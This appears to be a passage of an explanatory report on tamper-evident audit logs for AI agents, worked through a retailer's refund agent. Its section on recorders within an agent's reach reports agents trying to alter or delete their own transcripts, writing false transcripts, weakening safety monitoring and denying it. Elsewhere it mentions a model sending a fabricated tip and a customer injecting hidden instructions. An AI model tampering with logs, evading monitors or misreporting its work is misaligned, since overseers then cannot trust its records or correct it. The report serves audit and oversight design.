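If the customer's refund is record 1, the retailer needs to give her only the hash of record 2 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. She hashes her record, combines the result with the hash of record 2, combines that with the hash of records 3 and 4, and compares the final hash with the witness's top hash.

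Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 10,000 records needs about 14 hashes, because 13 doublings cover only 8,192 records and 14 cover 16,384. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports 448-byte proofs for a log of that size, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. One of the 14 is the hash of a neighbouring customer's record, so the retailer should add a random number to short records before hashing them, to prevent someone from guessing their contents from the hashes.

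In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted hash trees to logs kept by an untrusted party. They estimate that proving one event is present in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, whereas the proof took 3 kilobytes with their prototype.

Their tree also provides a proof that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one. The witness can request this proof at each visit and check it against the hash it stored an hour earlier. It would then detect a rewrite of older records within an hour, without reading the 417 new ones.

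Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs. If the operator knows that nobody will check a particular entry, it can change that entry without being caught. After the next witness visit, the retailer could send each customer her record and its 14 hashes so that she could check it herself. Few customers would check, but the retailer couldn't know which ones.

A hash tree is no harder to rebuild than a hash chain. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop the recording software, change the stored records and rebuild the tree. To detect the change, a reader would need a copy of the old top hash kept somewhere else.

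### Deleting old records without breaking the chain

The retailer plans to delete most conversations after two months and to keep the core fields for six years. If each entry's hash covers the full conversation, no one can recalculate that hash after the text is deleted.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' tool calls on a separate machine, hashes a fingerprint of the content rather than the stored text, so an auditor can still verify the chain after the text is deleted. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted text, keeps the entry and its fingerprint, and adds an entry recording the deletion. The auditor can still see what the system decided.

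After six years, the retailer will want to delete the entries too. It can remove the oldest ones and keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the new starting value. If the witness has the same hash, an auditor can confirm that the retailer removed only entries up to that point. An operator that must delete some old events but keep others can use Crosby and Wallach's tree to prove that it deleted only events that an agreed rule allowed.

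### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection from 0 to 3. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The last column below applies each level to the refund example.

| Level | What it requires | Who could still hide the £24 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing | Anyone who can write to the log |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes connect them | An administrator who can lift the restriction |
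| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it | Anyone who can rewrite the rest of the chain |
| 3: signed | Digital signatures on entries or batches, which outsiders can check | Whoever holds the signing key, or anyone who can remove the latest entries if the refund is among them |

The levels describe different techniques, and a higher level doesn't always give better protection. A hash chain in an ordinary file is at level 2, but an administrator can rewrite it as easily as a file at level 1. The retailer can combine techniques by keeping a hash chain in storage that its own administrators can't unlock.

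The scale also has no level for an outside witness. Nian and colleagues place Aegis, the program that intercepts tool calls, at level 3 because it signs and chains its records. But if the retailer ran Aegis and held the key, the retailer could rewrite the log and sign it again. A level 2 log with an independent witness would be better evidence against the retailer than a level 3 log without one. An operator that reports its level should also say who holds the keys and who stores the latest hash.

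Even a witness doesn't help detect unrecorded actions or entries that were false when written. Zhao cites a test in which a hash chain kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 such omissions and fabrications.

### Tests of a complete system

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine several of these defences and test what each one adds. Their recorder links records in a hash chain and builds a hash tree for each batch of 100. A further hash connects each batch to the one before:

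R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

The recorder computes a top hash for each batch of records and publishes values derived from these hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If somebody later deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records. The contents of the records stay off the ledger, and the operator can encrypt each record under its own key. An auditor investigating three refunds can then receive three keys and learn nothing about the other records, though anyone given the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

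The researchers attacked a log of 10,000 artificial records at ten positions, including the last two. The results show the share of attacks that each version detected:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

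No version raised a false alarm. The chain missed only changes to the last record. Its detection rates were 90% because that record was one of the ten positions tested. The log held 10,000 records, so the chain would detect close to 100% of randomly placed changes.

That would still be too favourable to the chain, because the simulated attacker didn't recalculate the later hashes. An attacker who did could change any record undetected if there were no outside copy of the chain's latest hash. The tree caught changes to the last record by comparing it with a hash stored when the batch closed, which works only if the attacker can't replace that hash too. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting that the end of a log is missing after a break-in requires copies on another machine. The last row is the most relevant to a dispute with an operator, and publishing the hashes was the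 only measure that made a difference there.

The complete system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The extra time and storage are too small to be a reason for a retailer to skip these protections.

### Who should hold the latest hash

Halo-record is a simpler tool that a developer can add to an agent with one line of Python. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the tool writes each action as one line in a hash-chained file that anyone can verify without a key or an account. Its developer, Brian Kuan, doesn't claim that the file is enough on its own. A company could delete a day's records and recalculate the chain, so customers need a witness that the company doesn't run.

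Kuan hopes to fund the project by selling a witness service, so he has a financial interest in this argument, but the four-refund example shows that it is correct. The tool's users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out, and the article gives no performance measurements. The tool stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original arguments of tool calls. The retailer would have to make sure the summaries still include refund amounts, because otherwise an auditor couldn't check them against the £20 limit.

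No single company controls a public ledger. Anyone who has a record and its proof can check it, even if the operator has gone out of business, and the parties to a dispute don't have to agree on a custodian beforehand. The cost of publishing depends heavily on the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and estimated costs from assumed fees. At those fees, publishing hourly would cost the retailer about $20 a year on a secondary network built on top of Ethereum and about $60,000 a year on Ethereum itself.

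The ledger has practical limits even at $20. It stores only hashes, so the retailer still has to preserve the records and hand them over. A reader has to learn from another source which entries belong to the retailer. The retailer could also delay publishing while it altered recent records, and nobody would notice unless someone was checking that it published on schedule.

The retailer's outside accountant could be a simple custodian, receiving an automatic message every hour with the count and latest hash. This is cheap, and a court would understand it easily. The accountant might lose the messages or help the retailer falsify them, but a second custodian reduces both risks.

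Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say a timestamping service or a shared transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when two parties have already agreed on an auditor. They did not test their system against these alternatives, so their experiments don't show that a public ledger works better.

For refunds of up to £20, the separate custodian is a better choice than a public ledger. A public ledger makes more sense when a dispute arises between organisations that have never agreed on a custodian. Even the retailer and its damage-check supplier don't need a public ledger, because they sign a contract before they exchange any photos, and it could require each to store the other's latest hash every hour. Their interests would conflict in a dispute about a wrong damage score, so neither would have much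 reason to help the other falsify its log. They might cooperate against a customer, though, so the accountant should have the hashes too.

In the IETF's approach, an operator registers a signed statement with an independent service, which adds it to its own log and returns a transparency receipt proving that the statement is there. Mih argues that an operator needs a receipt only when it has to prove a record to someone who might deny it, and that a party with no stake in the dispute must be able to check the proof. Under this rule, the operator doesn't have to obtain a receipt for every £14 refund.

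A receipt can reveal only changes made after registration. If the retailer first registers a March refund in August, after a customer complains, the receipt can't show whether anyone changed the record in between. A sensible compromise would be to register the top hash every hour and produce proofs for single refunds only on request.

### When a check fails

A chain can break even if nobody tampered with the log. Two programs writing at once can damage an entry, as happened in Jing's tests, and a software update can change how the recorder writes a number. Agent Flight Recorder uses a strict binary format because ordinary text formats can represent the same data in several ways.

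The checking software in *aiAuthZ* finds the first break in the log and reports whether an entry's number is missing, its link to the previous entry is wrong, or its own hash doesn't match its content. This gives the auditor a first clue about what happened. Editing an amount would normally cause a hash mismatch, and deleting an entry would leave a gap in the numbers.

The auditor should copy the damaged log before anyone repairs it, then find the last witness visit whose hash still matches the log. If the 13:00 hash matches and the 14:00 hash doesn't, the records up to 13:00 are unchanged since that visit, and the first change is in one of the roughly 417 records that followed. The auditor can check the payments among them against the provider's ledger in a few minutes, but will need a backup to recover any records of refusals.

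## What an unaltered log still cannot show

When every hash matches, the auditor knows that nobody has changed the records since the witness stored its copy of the latest hash. The auditor still does not know whether the recorder missed some of the agent's actions or wrote false entries, which produce valid hashes just as true ones do.

### Refunds that nobody recorded

A hash chain cannot reveal a refund that was never recorded. The entries before and after it link together normally, and no number is missing from the sequence because the recorder numbers only the entries it writes. An auditor who read every entry still wouldn't find the refund, so even a very large sample measures errors only among recorded refunds.

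The remedy is reconciliation, which means comparing the log with a record that somebody else keeps. Suppose the retailer compares its log with the payment provider's ledger after every 10,000 logged refunds, or about every 32 hours, and the ledger shows 10,012 payments for the same period. If every logged refund has a matching payment, the recorder missed 12 refunds.

The totals alone can mislead. If three of the logged refunds never reached the provider, only 9,997 payments have a record and the recorder missed 15. The retailer therefore has to match the two lists line by line, using the reference number that both contain, and look into whatever remains:

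| Result of matching | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A payment with no record | A refund by another route, or a lost entry | Find out which credential made the payment |
| A record with no payment | A failed payment, a refund waiting for the nightly batch, or a false entry | Wait for the batch, then ask the provider |
| A match with different amounts | A fault in the recorder, or a false entry | Take the provider's figure as the amount paid |
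| Two payments for one record | A retry that paid twice | Look for the first attempt |

Suppose the credentials show that staff made seven of the 12 payments by hand on the provider's website and the agent made the other five. Two of those five date from a minute when the recorder had crashed. The other three came from an old script that calls the provider directly, so the retailer should remove the payment credential from the script. It should also add the 12 missing entries at the end of the log, with the date it added them.

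Twelve payments in 10,012 is about 0.12%, but they could total more than £240 (£20 each) because payments that bypassed the gateway also bypassed the £20 limit. The retailer should check the amounts before deciding that the gap is minor.

Reconciliation also depends on the quality of the other record. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, which covers advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns that a fully connected log source can still be useless if its data arrive late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps. The retailer can check whether each day's ledger file arrives by the next morning and has a reference number on every line.

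A match between the agent's log and the payment provider's ledger is evidence only for facts the provider knows first-hand, such as the amount, card and time of a refund. If the ledger also lists "damaged goods" as the reason, the provider copied that from the retailer's request, so the match is not evidence that the goods were damaged.

### Actions with no counterpart

Refunds are easy to reconcile because another company takes part in them. Surapani and colleagues point out that the software choosing an action, the user who asked for it, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. Each separate party may have its own record. But their definition of a tool call also includes low-risk reads, many of which involve no other party whose record could be compared with the log.

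| Action | Possible second record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The payment provider's ledger | Why the agent paid |
| Email to a customer | An outside mail company's delivery log | Whether the message was accurate |
| Order lookup | The order database's access log | Whether the agent needed that order |
| Reading a file on its own machine | The operating system's records, if the operator keeps them | What the agent did with the contents |
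| Refusing a claim in chat | The customer's copy of the conversation | How many other customers the agent refused |
| Writing a note to its own memory | Usually none | Nearly everything |

Reading a file moves no money and changes nothing, so nobody outside the retailer has a reason to record it. If the agent opens a list of customers' addresses and the recorder misses it, auditors won't be able to find the gap by comparing the log with outside records.

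The operating system's own records can partly fill this gap. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), about a commercial monitoring product, gives the vendor's early figure of about seven operating-system processes for every action in an agent's log. Most of these are presumably small programs that help carry out the logged action, so the figure doesn't mean that agents hide six out of seven actions. Such records could show that a program opened the address list at 10:41, but not why. Because they come from the retailer's own machine, they can be used to check the agent and the recorder, but not the retailer.

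Sometimes the retailer can create a counterpart. It could move the address list to a separate service that logs each request. It could also plant a decoy file that no task requires and raise an alert whenever anything reads it. However, an agent that misuses only real files would never trigger the alert.

When the agent refuses a refund, an outside mail company could send the customer a notice. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions in a day and pays 7,412 refunds, the mail company should have sent 2,588 notices. This count would still miss customers whom the agent turned down in chat without triggering a notice. To find them, the retailer can search for refund conversations that ended with neither a payment nor a notice.

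### Entries that were false from the start

An entry can be false without anyone lying. The payment tool might report success for a refund that the customer's bank later rejects, or a wrong clock might make a manager's approval appear to come before a payment when it came after. The recorder hashes a false entry just as it would a true one. A witness can help a little with clock errors, because if its 14:00 count doesn't include the approval, the recorder wrote that entry after 14:00, even if the entry gives an earlier time. The count doesn't show whether the manager approved the refund.

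Careful wording prevents some false entries. If the jug was intact but the customer said otherwise, "customer reports that the jug arrived broken" is still true, but "jug arrived broken" is false. When another system has a first-hand record of a fact, the recorder should copy that system's reply. If the payment provider signs its replies, the signature proves that the report of an £18 payment came from the provider and was not made up by the agent or the retailer, though the report could still be wrong.

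Reconciliation will find a log entry of £14 for a payment of £24, even when the hash chain is intact, but it can't find a falsehood that every party has accepted. If a customer sends a photo of somebody else's broken jug, the records of the agent, the damage checker and the payment provider will all agree.

The retailer would have to inspect the jug itself to know whether it was broken. It could ask one in 50 customers who send photos, chosen at random, to return the item with a prepaid label. At 200 photos a day and £4 a parcel, this would cost £16 a day and bring in up to 120 items a month. If six of 120 were intact, the estimated share of false claims would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 11%. Customers who never return the item would make the estimate less certain, since some will have thrown a broken item away and others will have had none to send.

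### A recorder within the agent's reach

If an agent can change the recorder's code or settings, it can alter an entry before the recorder hashes it, and the hash chain will then protect the wrong version.

Agents have interfered with records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI agents in July's cybersecurity evaluation had looked for ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. It also found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, always on a small scale. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of a report by The Verge, OpenAI disclosed in October two internal incidents in which agents weakened safety monitoring during coding tasks, and in one of them the agent then denied it.

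The 7% is not an estimate for a refund agent, because the agents that METR studied had a motive. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI's two incidents are closer to ordinary work, but they don't give a rate because the total number of tasks is unknown. In both, the agent seems to have applied an example or an earlier instruction too broadly. OpenAI is still studying whether its models are inclined to evade monitoring.

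Better figures may take some time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment, including through field studies and incident monitoring. But the retailer doesn't need a rate before it acts, because keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach takes little effort and also protects the log from accidents.

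Telling an agent to leave the log alone would not be enough to protect it. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but together they still allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations on which they gave a readable decision. That test was about approvals rather than logs, but it casts doubt on any control that consists only of a sentence in the prompt. Jing's design gives the agent no write access to the log, the policy file or the program that applies the policy. It also stores fingerprints of the policy and the program where the agent cannot reach them, so that later changes to either can be detected.

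The retailer can run its recorder on a different machine, under an account whose password the agent doesn't have. The recorder should also write a short entry every minute when it has nothing else to record. Without these entries, a five-minute gap in the log at four in the morning could mean that no customers wrote or that the recorder had stopped.

### Who can write, read and delete

Moving the recorder protects the log from the agent but not from the retailer, which often has the most to lose from a damaging record. The retailer decides what the recorder captures and answers the auditor's requests. It also holds the signing key, so signatures don't protect the log from it. A witness can't supply a missing record because it has only hashes, so someone other than the retailer has to hold a copy.

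Under separate custody, no single party has the rights to write, read and delete:

| Party | Write | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | No | Only the total already refunded on an order | No |
| Recorder | New entries only | No | No |
| Retailer's staff | No | The cases they handle | No |
| Outside storage company | No | No, because it has no key | Yes, on the agreed date, unless a case is still open |
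| Auditor | No | Yes, with a key | No |

The recorder sends the storage company an encrypted copy of each entry as soon as it writes the entry. The storage company can't read the copies without the key, which the auditor holds. The auditor can't delete anything. If the retailer claims to have lost the records of 1,140 wrongly refused customers, the auditor can get them from the storage company. The core fields take up about 20 megabytes a day, so storage costs almost nothing. The main drawback is that personal data are now kept in a second place, and the copy has to follow the same retention schedule as the original.

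The principle is old. As Jing notes, NIST's catalogue of security controls includes separating duties and protecting audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion. Jing also cites a warning that separation of duties works for people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents may be able to do so by routing requests through one another. Two agents with the same administrator or the same credentials should therefore not count as separate parties.

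*When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public papers and documents describing agents. Only four clearly showed that whoever checked an agent's work was independent of the agent.

Separate custody can't protect an entry that the recorder never sent. A retailer that wanted to hide certain refunds could configure its recorder to skip them, and they would be missing from both copies. Reconciling the log with the payment provider's ledger would still find them, so the auditor should get that ledger directly from the provider.

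### Official practices on records

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST released on 16 October 2026 together with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agent incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it "may also apply to deployers".

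The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions. A refund agent that bypassed its limit and paid out £5,000 might meet this definition, but a single £24 refund probably wouldn't be significant enough. If a customer had tricked the agent into paying by hiding instructions in a message, the action would count as instructed under this definition, so it would not be the primary cause of a control incident.

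National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's summary, lists several practices on records:

- Agents should have no access to monitoring processes and logs, and no way to interfere with them.
- Logs should be tamper-resistant and time-stamped, with enough detail to reconstruct tool calls and reasoning traces.
- Operators should preserve rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation needs them.
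- People should verify the key facts of an incident, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also have a policy for shutting agents down when monitoring fails or is tampered with, and should confirm that logging works before restarting them.

A retailer could adopt most of these practices, but they appear weaker on custody of the logs. The recommendations include independent auditors, but neither summary mentions anyone outside the operator holding a copy. If the operator has the only copy and says it is gone, an auditor can't do much.

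TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, makes a related criticism. The practices call for monitoring the model, the software that runs it, the machine and the network, but not the identity systems and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Those systems keep logs that the agent doesn't write.

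More suitable guidance for ordinary businesses may follow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study how logging should change for AI incidents, and may update its general guide to log management as a result.

### Reasons that were not the cause

A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not match what led to the decision. A hash can prove that the agent wrote "photo too blurred to show damage" at 10:41, but not that the blur was why it refused the claim. Leaving explanations out of the rule checks prevents a false one from authorising a payment, but a manager who believes it could still spend a week working on photo quality when the fault lies elsewhere.

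The retailer can test an explanation by changing one suspected cause and keeping everything else the same. Suppose an auditor suspects the agent treats customers who write poor English more harshly. The auditor prepares two versions of the message in each of 400 past claims, one fluent and one full of mistakes, with identical facts and photos. In the replay, the agent refuses 40 of the fluent claims and 72 of those with mistakes. The agent mentions the photo in every explanation, but the photos can't account for the difference because they are the same in both versions.

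Some of the difference could be chance, because a model may decide the same claim differently on another run. The auditor should therefore run the fluent versions again. If the agent then refuses 44 of them, chance variation is much too small to explain 32 extra refusals.

The test shows that the message's wording affects the decision, but not how it does so. The retailer can still act on this result, for example by replacing the free-text message with a form that has fields only for the item, the problem and a photo, then repeating the test.

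An agent's written explanations may become less useful over time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), some of the most useful techniques for monitoring AI systems could degrade as the technology develops. An audit that relies on tool calls, ledgers and tests would be less affected if written explanations became less reliable.

### What a log cannot prevent

If the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, a complete and truthful log will show the retailer whom to notify and who approved the rule that allowed the email, but the stranger will still have the address. Harmful actions can also be discovered late. TechRadar mentions a case in which an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the tip went undetected for 72 days.

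Reading records quickly can limit damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes an evaluation in which AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. Besides a log, this required someone ready to act while the agent was still running.

Repairing the harm also takes more than a log, and few designs describe how to do it. Only two of the papers and documents covered in *When Agents Act Unwatched* clearly showed a way to stop, reverse or repair an agent's action.

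The usual reply is that people and organisations behave better when they expect an audit. Suppose the retailer's contract requires the supplier of the damage checker to retest it after every model update. Each test costs the supplier £1,000, and the penalty for skipping one is £5,000. If an audit has a 30% chance of exposing an untested update, the expected penalty is £1,500, so running the test is cheaper. If the supplier holds the only record of its updates, the chance might fall to 10% and the expected penalty to £500, making it cheaper to skip the test. Having someone else keep a record too therefore affects how the supplier behaves as well as what an auditor can later prove.

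The same reasoning applies to the retailer's own staff. A manager who knows that an auditor will see every override has a reason not to approve a friend's claim. But the effect disappears if nobody reads the log, or if people face no consequences for the misconduct it reveals.

Deterrence also works only on choices. Nobody chooses to have the agent misread a 30-day returns window as 14 days, so no penalty can deter the misreading itself. The prospect of an audit can at most persuade the person responsible for a new deployment to test it on a few hundred old claims before it goes live.
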